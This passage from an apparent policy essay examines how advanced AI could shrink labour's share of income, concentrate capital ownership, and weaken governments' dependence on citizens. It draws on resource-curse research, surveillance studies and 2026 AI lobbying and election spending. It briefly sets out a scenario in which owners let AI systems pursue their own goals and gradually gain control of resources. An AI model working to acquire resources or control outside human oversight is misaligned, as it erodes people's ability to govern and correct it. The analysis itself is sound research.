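Other economists are less pessimistic about pay. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an Anthropic advisory council, assumes that AI will be able to do any work given enough compute, and that compute is limited but keeps growing. The paper divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, is essential to growth. Supplementary work, perhaps including live performance and hospitality, can stay fixed while everything else expands.

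In his model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. From then on, a worker's wage cannot exceed the value of the compute that would replace her. If it takes $40 of compute to do what a nurse does in an hour, no hospital will pay a nurse more than $40 an hour. But if nursing is a bottleneck, the hospital will pay close to that, because compute used for nursing is not available for anything else. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, so there is no financial reason to automate their work.

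Restrepo's model also sets a ceiling on the labour share:

labour share ≤ human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

Human compute is the computing power it would take to reproduce everyone's work. Restrepo puts each human brain at roughly 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers at 10^21. With eight billion people, machine compute would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold before the ceiling on labor's share of income fell to 50%. Since this is only a ceiling, the share could fall much sooner for other reasons. In the long run, labor's share approaches zero and almost all income goes to the owners of compute.

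Restrepo argues that total wages still never drop below their level before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved.

Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's are closer than they seem, because they start from different economies. Restrepo starts from one with no compute. In the table above, total wages also end at 1.0, their level when machines did nothing. Korinek and Suh call this a collapse because their simulations start from an economy where machines already do 61% of tasks and have raised wages a long way. Workers in a zone without AI would still want today's tractors, land and electricity, and the AI economy would bid for them too. Restrepo concedes that his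 argument fails if output depends on other scarce resources, though he expects AI to help expand their supply.

His guarantee also covers only the total. Automation is gradual when compute is scarce, which gives workers time to move between tasks. If compute is plentiful and the obstacle is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can spread at once, and workers who had only that task left take a sudden pay cut.

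Several newer models explain why this might take a long time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can invert a matrix instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, so growth cannot take off until machines can do nearly all of the tasks in production. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The slow human tasks hold output back, and in a competitive market the people who do them earn well.

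*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the lasting bottleneck will be checking AI's work. On this account, firms that expand AI labour without enough human oversight would pile up output that only appears valuable. Human checkers would be in a strong position as long as AI cannot reliably check other AI.

Physical work could also slow the fall in labour's share of income. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks take far more compute than mental ones, and finds that they keep the labour share up for most of a century, though it still reaches zero by year 100. That timing depends on the assumption that compute grows only about 22% a year. By the paper's numbers, compute has to grow a hundred-million-fold before machines take over the physical work, which would take 27 years if compute doubled every year. Physical work protects the labour share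 permanently only if some of it is impossible to automate or compute stops growing.

The models disagree about pay and about how long workers have, but they mostly agree that labour's share of income becomes very small once AI can do nearly everything.

### The labour share has been falling since before AI

The US labour share was 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This was the lowest since records began in 1947, Jamie McGeever wrote in a Reuters column in February 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the share had fallen to 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), slightly below the first estimate of 52.9% reported in Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026).

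The latest figure, for the third quarter, is 53.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The agency revised its data back to 2021 after publishing the earlier figure, and 53.0% is the lowest value in the revised series, so it does not show a recovery. Over the year to that quarter, hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0% and output per hour rose 2.1%. Workers were getting slightly richer while their share fell, as in the upper rows of the table.

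The official figure of 53% and the stable figure of about 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that workers' share has just fallen by seven percentage points. Kulveit and colleagues give a round figure for the whole economy. The official series covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces). It leaves out government and nonprofits, which pay out most of the value they add as wages, and the value of living in one's own home, which earns nobody a wage.

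A slow decline is also easy to miss in a round figure that covers a century. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) use a series for the whole US economy that fell by an average of 0.1% a year from 1954 to 2019, enough to bring a share of 64% down to 60%. They also quote a much steeper fall, from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, which they credit to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

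Workers' share of income had already fallen this far by 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused the decline. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes even the recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and investment. He thinks AI has so far only added to concentration, and that workers' share could fall below 50%.

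Economists disagree about what caused it. McGeever lists three possible causes: machines and software replaced workers, companies moved labour-intensive work abroad, and weaker unions won smaller raises. McGeever also cites an estimate from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, that productivity rose more than 90% between 1980 and 2025 while hourly pay rose 33%. Autor and Kausik add ageing populations and changes in market structure, including a shift in sales to a few very profitable firms that employ few people for their size.

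Technology and market power should affect income shares differently. If machines replaced workers, a larger fraction of income should go to paying for machines. Barkai, in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), found that the fraction paid for capital had fallen along with the fraction paid to workers, and that pure profit, what remains after paying for both, had grown. That points towards market power. However, pure profit is calculated by subtraction, so any error in estimating the cost of capital carries over into the profit estimate.

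Part of the decline in labor's share of U.S. income may come from how statisticians measure it. A self-employed plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and statisticians have to decide how to split it. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin attributed about a third of the fall in the official figure to the method used for this split. They considered offshoring the most promising explanation for the rest.

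The cause matters for what a falling share does to pay. Autor and Kausik start from a simple identity:

average wage = labour share × output per hour of work

If automation cuts workers' share of income by 1% and raises output per hour by more than 1%, wages rise. According to one study, a 1% fall in the share raises the average US wage by an estimated 2.4%, and would also raise wages in eleven other rich countries. The study attributes about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. But these estimates assume competitive markets. If firms reduce the share by using market power, according to the study, wages fall too and workers get nothing in return.

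The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Autor and Kausik's formula includes the logarithm of capital per hour of work, whose value depends on the unit of measurement. Their US result implies a value of about 5.3, or roughly $200 of capital per hour. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, the value is about −1.6, and with nothing else changed, the formula would imply that a falling labor share lowers wages. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns small changes in an economy where people still do most of the work, so we can learn little from it about the bottom rows of the table. Autor and Kausik also warn that a falling share increases inequality, because so few people own most of the capital.

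### Young workers in exposed jobs

The labour share is too broad to show an early effect of AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford University, look instead at who is getting hired. They use records from ADP, a company that processes pay for millions of American workers, and rank occupations by how exposed they are to AI, meaning how much of the work it could do. They track employment by age group, starting before ChatGPT's release. They compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm to rule out causes that affect the whole firm, such as a bad year for sales.

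Their first results, in 2025, showed a 13% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs. *No Widespread Displacement*, their August 2026 update, did not find a general loss of jobs, but employment in this group was 19% below that of peers.

A gap of 19% compares young workers' employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 90 while employment in other jobs rises from 100 to 111, the gap is 19%. Comparing jobs within firms leaves other explanations open. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped as interest rates rose, and such a firm may cut its junior programmers while keeping its receptionists.

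Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied the use of AI chatbots in Danish workplaces and found effects on pay and hours close to zero. The two findings are compatible, because a firm that stops recruiting juniors leaves the pay and hours of its existing staff unchanged, at least for a while. Denmark also differs from the US, and the Danish study covers an earlier period, when AI was weaker.

All such research depends on measures of which jobs AI affects, and these are less reliable than they look. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) examines the most widely used scores, which a team led by OpenAI researchers published in 2023. An occupation's score reflects how many of its tasks a worker could do in half the time with a language model, without loss of quality. The scores are based on the AI of early 2023 and American job descriptions. When Yin and colleagues repeated the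 scoring with three newer models, average exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. The results differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Frank and colleagues compared a decade of exposure scores and found that they correlate weakly and that some point in opposite directions.

Better exposure scores might strengthen the Stanford result rather than weaken it. Lund and colleagues also describe a study by Dominski and Lee, who updated their scores as AI improved. They found that occupations with 10 points more exposure had employment declines that were 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points larger, as well as shorter hours. This is still a correlation. The evidence makes it likely that something is reducing openings for young people in jobs that AI can partly do, and plausible that AI is a large part of the cause. It doesn't show the economy-wide wage collapse of the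 AGI scenarios, but it is too early to expect that.

### If people own the machines

A falling labour share might not disempower humanity at all, because the income that leaves wages goes to owners, and owners are people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to Kulveit and colleagues, makes this case. Even if human work became worthless, people would still own companies, land and data centres, and AI could invest the income for them. The essay then considers whether AI systems could take the income instead:

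- If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital.
- If they do earn wages, their numbers can grow very quickly, so competition may push those wages down to what it costs to run them.
- If they earn more than that, governments can tax it at over 50% and give the money to people.

The essay's best point is that competition forces people to delegate but not to give up ownership. A person who lets AI run her business without supervision competes just as well as someone who gives the business away, and she keeps the profits. Kulveit and colleagues would have to explain how people would lose ownership. Whether an owner who never intervenes still controls anything is a separate question.

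The AI researcher Beren Millidge answers this kind of argument with the history of Europe's landed aristocracy. At the start of the industrial revolution, aristocrats owned the main form of capital, land. In most places they lost their dominance without having their land confiscated, because the new wealth came from factories, railways and banks that other people built and ran. Estates became a small part of a much larger economy.

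A passive owner keeps a constant share of total wealth only if their own wealth, after taxes, mistakes and living expenses, grows as fast as the total. Suppose total wealth grows 18% a year, the rate at which Korinek and Suh's AGI economies grow, and a family's fortune grows 13%. After 30 years, the family is 39 times richer, but its share of total wealth has fallen by almost three-quarters. People who never needed wages can therefore lose relative power too.

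The comparison with aristocrats has weak points. Aristocrats held one kind of asset, often under legal arrangements that made it hard to sell, while a modern investor can own a share of every listed company, including new ones as they list. That helps less if the most valuable AI companies stay private, or if their founders keep most of the shares. More importantly, the aristocrats lost out to industrialists, who were people and could own factories, which an AI system cannot legally do. Unless that changes, whatever passive owners lose goes to more active human owners, who may be the people in charge of AI companies. The history is therefore better evidence that wealth will shift to a few people than that it will shift to machines.

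*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sketches one way AI systems could gain control of resources. People who are happy to let AI systems pursue their own goals would start more AI businesses than cautious people, and might come to believe those systems should control resources. Cautious investors would keep their money, but it would be a shrinking share of total wealth. This scenario depends on some owners choosing to let AI systems gain, and on AI that serves its owners imperfectly for years without anyone fixing it. Assuming developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people want, the essay rates the disempowerment of all humans as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among a few.

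### Who the owners are

Even if the ownership argument is completely right, ownership would protect humans as a group but do much less for most individuals because, as the essay acknowledges, only a small fraction of people own assets that generate significant income.

In the United States, more than half of families own some shares, directly or through a fund or retirement account, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. Most of them own very little. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts show that the wealthiest tenth of households holds close to 90% of household-owned shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half holds about 1%. These figures exclude workplace pensions, which are spread more evenly than shares. Houses are also spread more evenly, but owning the home you live in doesn't give you a claim on what AI produces.

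In the earlier example, AI raises owners' income from 40 to 910. If capital income were distributed the way shares are in the United States, the wealthiest tenth would get about 819 of the 910, and the poorer half would get about 9, up from 0.4 before AI. The poorer half's capital income would grow as fast as everyone else's, but they would still have almost nothing to live on except wages. Outside the rich countries, billions of people own no shares at all.

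Workers could in principle become owners of capital by investing. In the best case Autor and Kausik describe, automation raises wages and workers invest the increase. The models imply that the time to invest is while wages are still rising, when people feel least need to save against losing them. Workers may also have to pay a high price for shares, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect a company to replace labour. People who spend their whole wage on rent and food cannot invest at all.

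The other way is collective ownership. Norway, for example, puts its oil profits into a national investment fund. Autor and Kausik cite it as an exception among mineral-rich countries, many of which have wide inequality, little democracy and a low share of income going to workers. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing what it earns. Either could give people with no shares and no job a secure income, but it would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their work.

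## Would governments still answer to citizens they needed less?

Governments need money, people willing to use force on their behalf, and people to run their offices. Most governments get these from their own citizens, which gives citizens implicit influence. If AI generated the money and did the work instead, a government could keep its laws and elections unchanged and still have less reason to listen to its citizens.

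### Paying for the state

People can make taxes hard to collect by taking payment in cash, moving abroad or working less. *The Political Resource Curse*, by Wiens, Poast and Clark, draws on historical research that explains democratic institutions partly by this problem. In this account, rulers who needed money from people able to withhold it had to promise something in return, and a parliament made their promises believable. But the political scientist John Waterbury, quoted in Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that harsh taxes in the Middle East set off revolts without leading to pressure for democracy.

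Modern governments rely heavily on taxing work. According to the Congressional Budget Office, individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in about 84% of US federal revenue in fiscal year 2025, and corporate taxes about 9%. Income tax also falls on dividends, business profits and capital gains, so the share of revenue that comes from work is smaller, probably around two-thirds. In the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions each bring in about a quarter of tax revenue. Taxes on spending bring in nearly another third, and most people pay these from what they earn by working.

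In the earlier example of an economy transformed by AI, total pay rose from 60 to 90 while owners' income rose from 40 to 910. Suppose the government takes 30% of pay and 15% of owners' income throughout.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on pay | 18 | 27 |
| Tax on owners' income | 6 | 136.5 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 163.5 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 16% |
| Share of revenue that comes from work | 75% | 17% |

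This government is nearly seven times richer, though its revenue is a smaller share of the economy. It could bring revenue back to 24% of output by taxing owners at about 23%, but it would then depend on them for almost nine-tenths of its money. By Wiens and colleagues' logic, it would have to bargain with owners instead of workers, since an AI company can book its profits abroad or build its next data centre in another country. This would shift influence from most people to a few, even without lobbying.

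Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect the tax base to shrink in two stages. As AI replaces workers, governments could rely more on taxing what people buy. Later, if AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources, taxing human consumption would no longer raise enough revenue, and governments would have to tax the AI systems. Even in the first stage, if people live on state payments, a tax on their spending only collects money that the government has just paid out.

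Economists disagree about how to tax AI. In 2024, staff at the International Monetary Fund advised against a special tax on AI because they thought it would slow productivity growth. They favoured stronger taxes on income from capital in general. With either kind of tax, the government could stay solvent while needing fewer of its citizens to be employed.

### Orders that people can refuse

Governments also depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours of its declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited the vote to soldiers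 and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

One person's refusal to follow orders often changes nothing. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese government jailed him and used other commanders. Refusal protects people when a ruler needs many others to cooperate and cannot replace them in time.

A ruler who needs fewer people to carry out an order faces fewer possible refusals. Suppose an operation needs ten irreplaceable commanders, and each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is only 35%. If drones and automated surveillance reduce the number to two, the chance that both obey is 81%. Real officers watch one another before deciding, so a large force may be more or less likely to obey than in this example.

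Officials can refuse too, usually more quietly. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of about 200 political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. An automated audit system would have processed the list unless someone had designed it to reject such requests.

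Human officials also take bribes and lose the files of people they dislike. Software can apply rules more evenly and keep better records. An automated tax office might treat citizens more fairly in ordinary years, and leave them worse off only when a leader orders something illegal that human officials might have refused to do.

Developers could try to build the safeguard into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially agents that work for governments. Citizens would keep some protection, but the power to refuse would belong to whoever wrote and updated the AI's rules, rather than to thousands of people acting on their own consciences. If nobody could override the systems, that power would have passed to AI.

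### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predict what governments would do once they needed people less. They compare AI to oil. Both need enormous investment, tend to end up controlled by a few companies and states, and can bring in money without much help from the population.

A *rentier state* lives mainly on resource income and taxes its people little. It has little financial reason to build good schools, because educated citizens add almost nothing to its revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason. They argue that even if parents always want human teachers, as some critics say, the government will have no incentive to pay for the schools.

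Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil in two respects. Oil states still have to hire people to run their ministries and armies, but AI could do that work too. A country like Saudi Arabia also has a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them, because oil runs out or loses its market, whereas AI would keep improving.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They argue that the curse has begun if rich countries' revenue starts to look like that of resource exporters. But corporate tax revenue can also rise for ordinary reasons, such as a good year for profits, so the share of revenue from taxes on work would be a better sign.

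A comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows that resource money does not determine how a government treats people. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

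Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. On this account, Oman's people got clinics because their ruler had reason to fear them. Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove that fear, because rulers could use surveillance to spot nearly every serious opponent early and cheap autonomous drones to defeat an armed uprising. They also think such concessions are unstable, because a ruler who makes them under threat can take them back.

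Drago and Laine concede that an incentive does not guarantee an outcome, since institutions and cultures have a lot of inertia. But they claim that incentives outweigh this inertia in the long run, and the research on oil is the best available test of that claim.

### Does oil money hold back democracy?

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether its oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He allowed for other likely influences, including income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier score.

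States with more oil became less democratic. An increase of one standard deviation in oil exports (a typical difference between observations) was associated with a drop of 0.49 points in a state's democracy score over five years. For a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, where fuel exports equalled about 45% of GDP, the predicted loss was 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the rentier theory, because farming needs many workers and pays most of its income to private owners.

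Ross also tested why this happens. When he added the share of government revenue that came from taxes on income, profits and sales to his model, the effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding military spending shrank it by 6%. Low taxes therefore seem to explain only part of the harm, and their own effect disappeared within two or three years. This matters for the comparison with AI because Drago and Laine's argument relies heavily on taxes. Ross's measure combines corporate and personal taxes, so we cannot use it to learn what happens when a government replaces taxes on wages with taxes on AI companies.

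A deeper problem is that oil countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. A country with a long history of weak courts and strongmen might be undemocratic with or without oil. Statisticians can control for lasting differences by comparing each country only with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil was no longer statistically significant.

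Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their challenge on that kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800. They looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In 8 of them, more resource income went with less democracy, as the theory predicts. In 19 it went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also ran statistical models covering up to 163 countries and did not find that resource income reduced democracy.

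In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and made two objections. The first is that a country's own history does not show what would have happened without oil. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became much more so, which suggests that oil may have held the others back.

They also object that most of the two centuries of data cover years when countries produced almost no oil. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence of a curse before this change and clear evidence after about 1980. From then on, countries with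 little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

The size of the effect is less certain. When Andersen and Ross date the change to 1980, they estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. When they date it to 1984, the drop is 4.7 points, close to Ross's original estimate once both use the same scale. Moving the cut-off by four years makes the estimate almost five times as large, so the exact figure should not carry much weight.

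Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent went further in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (2016) and found no reliable long-run effect of oil on democracy among 61 oil producers, even after 1980. But when they used the most common measure of democracy, they had to leave out nine countries whose scores never changed, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. If oil money keeps a country permanently autocratic, its score will never change, so this method may miss the cases that matter most.

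The Gulf states create the opposite problem for studies that do find a resource curse. Waldner and Smith (2020), in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that oil affected which Arabian Peninsula states survived as independent countries. If small oil monarchies exist partly because of their oil, and similar places without oil became part of larger states, then the sample of countries contains too many oil-rich autocracies and too few oil-poor ones to compare them with.

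Ahmadov (2014) combined 29 studies and found that oil had a small negative effect on democracy overall. The effect was stronger in the Middle East and North Africa, but in Latin America oil was associated with more democracy. Ross (2015) concluded in a review that there was robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. There is less support for the idea that oil turns democracies into dictatorships.

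In their reply, Andersen and Ross argue that oil did little visible harm to democracy while private companies took most of the profit, and that the harm appeared after governments took over. A government that nationalised AI companies, or owned them through a national fund, would therefore resemble a rentier state more than one that left the profits to private companies. Yet a national fund is also one of the simplest ways to share AI income with everyone.

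### Why Norway escaped

Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Norway is also among the most democratic countries in the world. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when Norway found oil it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government. Voters and judges could already stop politicians from taking the money.

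Other evidence suggests that Norway was not just lucky. Wiens and colleagues used records of 166 countries, some going back to 1816, to test whether resource income affects democracies and autocracies differently. If an autocracy relies on resources about as much as Egypt does and has a 5% chance of being a democracy the next year, that chance falls to 3.8% if its reliance doubles. If its reliance instead rises by a quarter and stays there, the chance falls to 3.4% after ten years. More resource income had no measurable effect on whether existing democracies stayed democratic.

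Caselli and Tesei, in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes and Political Stability*, also found that windfalls made no difference in democracies but made autocracies more autocratic, mainly those that were only moderately entrenched. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a resource curse when they did not account for the democratic institutions each country already had, which suggests that some of the harm people blame on oil comes from institutions that were weak to begin with. Guyana, a newer case, has found a huge amount of oil for its size. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that the oil has not fundamentally changed the country's politics, although it has had only a few years to do so.

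If AI income works like oil income, democracies that are well established before it arrives therefore have a good chance of surviving it. But in countries without free and fair elections, AI income could help the people in charge stay in power, as oil income seems to have done.

However, AI might make a democracy need its citizens less than any democracy has before. Norway gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil, so it still needs people to work and pay taxes. It also needs them to serve as soldiers, police and officials. In the data that Wiens and colleagues used, every country in the group most reliant on resources was an autocracy. Their finding that democracies are safe comes from countries with modest resource income, so it may not hold for a government that gets most of its money and much of its labour from AI.

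### Mass armies and the vote

Drago and Laine also argue that the way states fight affects who has power within them. They cite *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts bronze weapons with iron ones. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield and the rest of the population. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, so states came to rely on massed infantry and power spread more widely.

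The same idea could explain why so many people got the vote around the time of the world wars. In 1918, after millions of men had served, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30. The US lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. If drones replaced citizen soldiers, citizens would lose this source of influence.

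The timing fits, but there are many exceptions. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. The Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history and no free elections. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but Southern states still kept most of them from voting. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) offers another explanation, that elites gave people the vote to prevent revolution. War could have made revolution more of a threat by teaching millions of men to use weapons.

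Democracies have also stopped needing mass armies without taking anyone's vote away. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the US in 1973. As with Norway's oil, people kept a right they already had, even though one reason for granting it was gone.

Voters may have got less from their governments after the wars that required mass armies. Scheve and Stasavage (*Taxing the Rich*, 2016) studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most steeply when they mobilised mass armies, because people thought those who did not fight should pay. Top tax rates fell in the decades after the wars. We would expect this if citizens kept their vote but lost some of their bargaining power, though globalisation and changing economic ideas could also explain it.

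### What governments already do with AI

Automation has already removed staff from some important government decisions, although governments have not replaced their officials with AI. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The system estimated fortnightly earnings by averaging annual tax records, which produced false debts for anyone with irregular work. Staff had previously checked such cases by hand and sent about 20,000 letters a year, while the automated system sent about 20,000 a week.

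Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it is a conservative example of what AI could do. The government no longer needed thousands of officials to agree that the debts they handled looked right, so it could pursue hundreds of thousands of people unlawfully for years. Citizens eventually stopped it by going to court, and the government paid back the money. They were able to enforce their legal rights without much help from the staff, but the process was slow.

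The US tax agency lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI and better computer systems could still improve tax collection. The administration had decided to shrink the government before anyone had shown that AI could do the work, so the cuts are better evidence of politicians' hopes than of AI's ability to replace workers.

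The best evidence about protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched local governments' purchases of facial recognition systems to records of unrest. Police bought more of these systems after protests in their area. Because people protest less in bad weather, the researchers used weather to test whether the systems reduced protest. Good weather brought out fewer protesters in places that had bought more facial recognition than it did elsewhere.

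Xu Xu found in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that after Chinese county governments acquired digital surveillance systems, they arrested more political activists, provided fewer public goods and spent more on public security, so the technology did not make police cheaper or unnecessary. Xu argues that the counties provided fewer public goods because a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone fairly content. The counties still relied on their residents for taxes and labour, and had only become better at finding those who might rebel.

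## Can economic gains from AI be turned into political influence?

A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have to bargain with them. Even without that dependence, the companies can already lobby officials, pay for election advertising, draft rules for governments that lack their own experts, and use their products to make political arguments to voters. This activity is fairly easy to count, but influence is harder to establish, because a company has it only if a law or an election would have turned out differently without the company's efforts.

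### Lobbying

Between July and September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying the US federal government, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, all company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but a watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight, gives a total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law, while the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. By the watchdog's count, the three companies spent 61% more than a year earlier.

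AI companies still spend small sums on lobbying. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, as UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports. Nvidia's market value has grown from $1.2 trillion to about $6 trillion since the end of 2023, but a company worth a hundredth as much could afford the same lobbyists, so AI wealth does not limit this kind of spending.

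Lobbying records also show little about what the lobbying achieved. Anthropic's filing lists the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centre developers pay for the electricity their centres use. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that such an entry doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, or whether it got its way. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, to $3.53 million. In June the government nevertheless used export controls to stop the spread of the company's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026).

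### The elections of November 2026

Much more money went into the congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI.

The super PAC Leading the Future supports a single national framework for AI in place of separate state rules. It received $125 million from donors including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First backs candidates who want stricter regulation, and its main fund raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta also set up its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*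 (Gold, 2025).

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results for the two networks, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| Network | Aim | Spending | Backed candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules that replace state rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

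Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. If its candidates already had an 85% chance of winning on average, about 41 of the 48 would have won without any help.

Contested races are more informative, and their record is mixed. In a Democratic primary in June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In South Carolina, industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Elon Musk, who runs several companies, including the AI company xAI, spent about $224 million supporting Republicans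 in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. A national swing towards the Democrats probably mattered more than any of this advertising.

Money may have more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries for this reason, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. In a safe seat, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, so a donor could gain influence there even if the money made no difference in the general election.

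Helping to elect a candidate also doesn't guarantee the policy a donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Its advertisement for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, didn't mention AI directly, so support for him is weak evidence of voters' views on AI policy.

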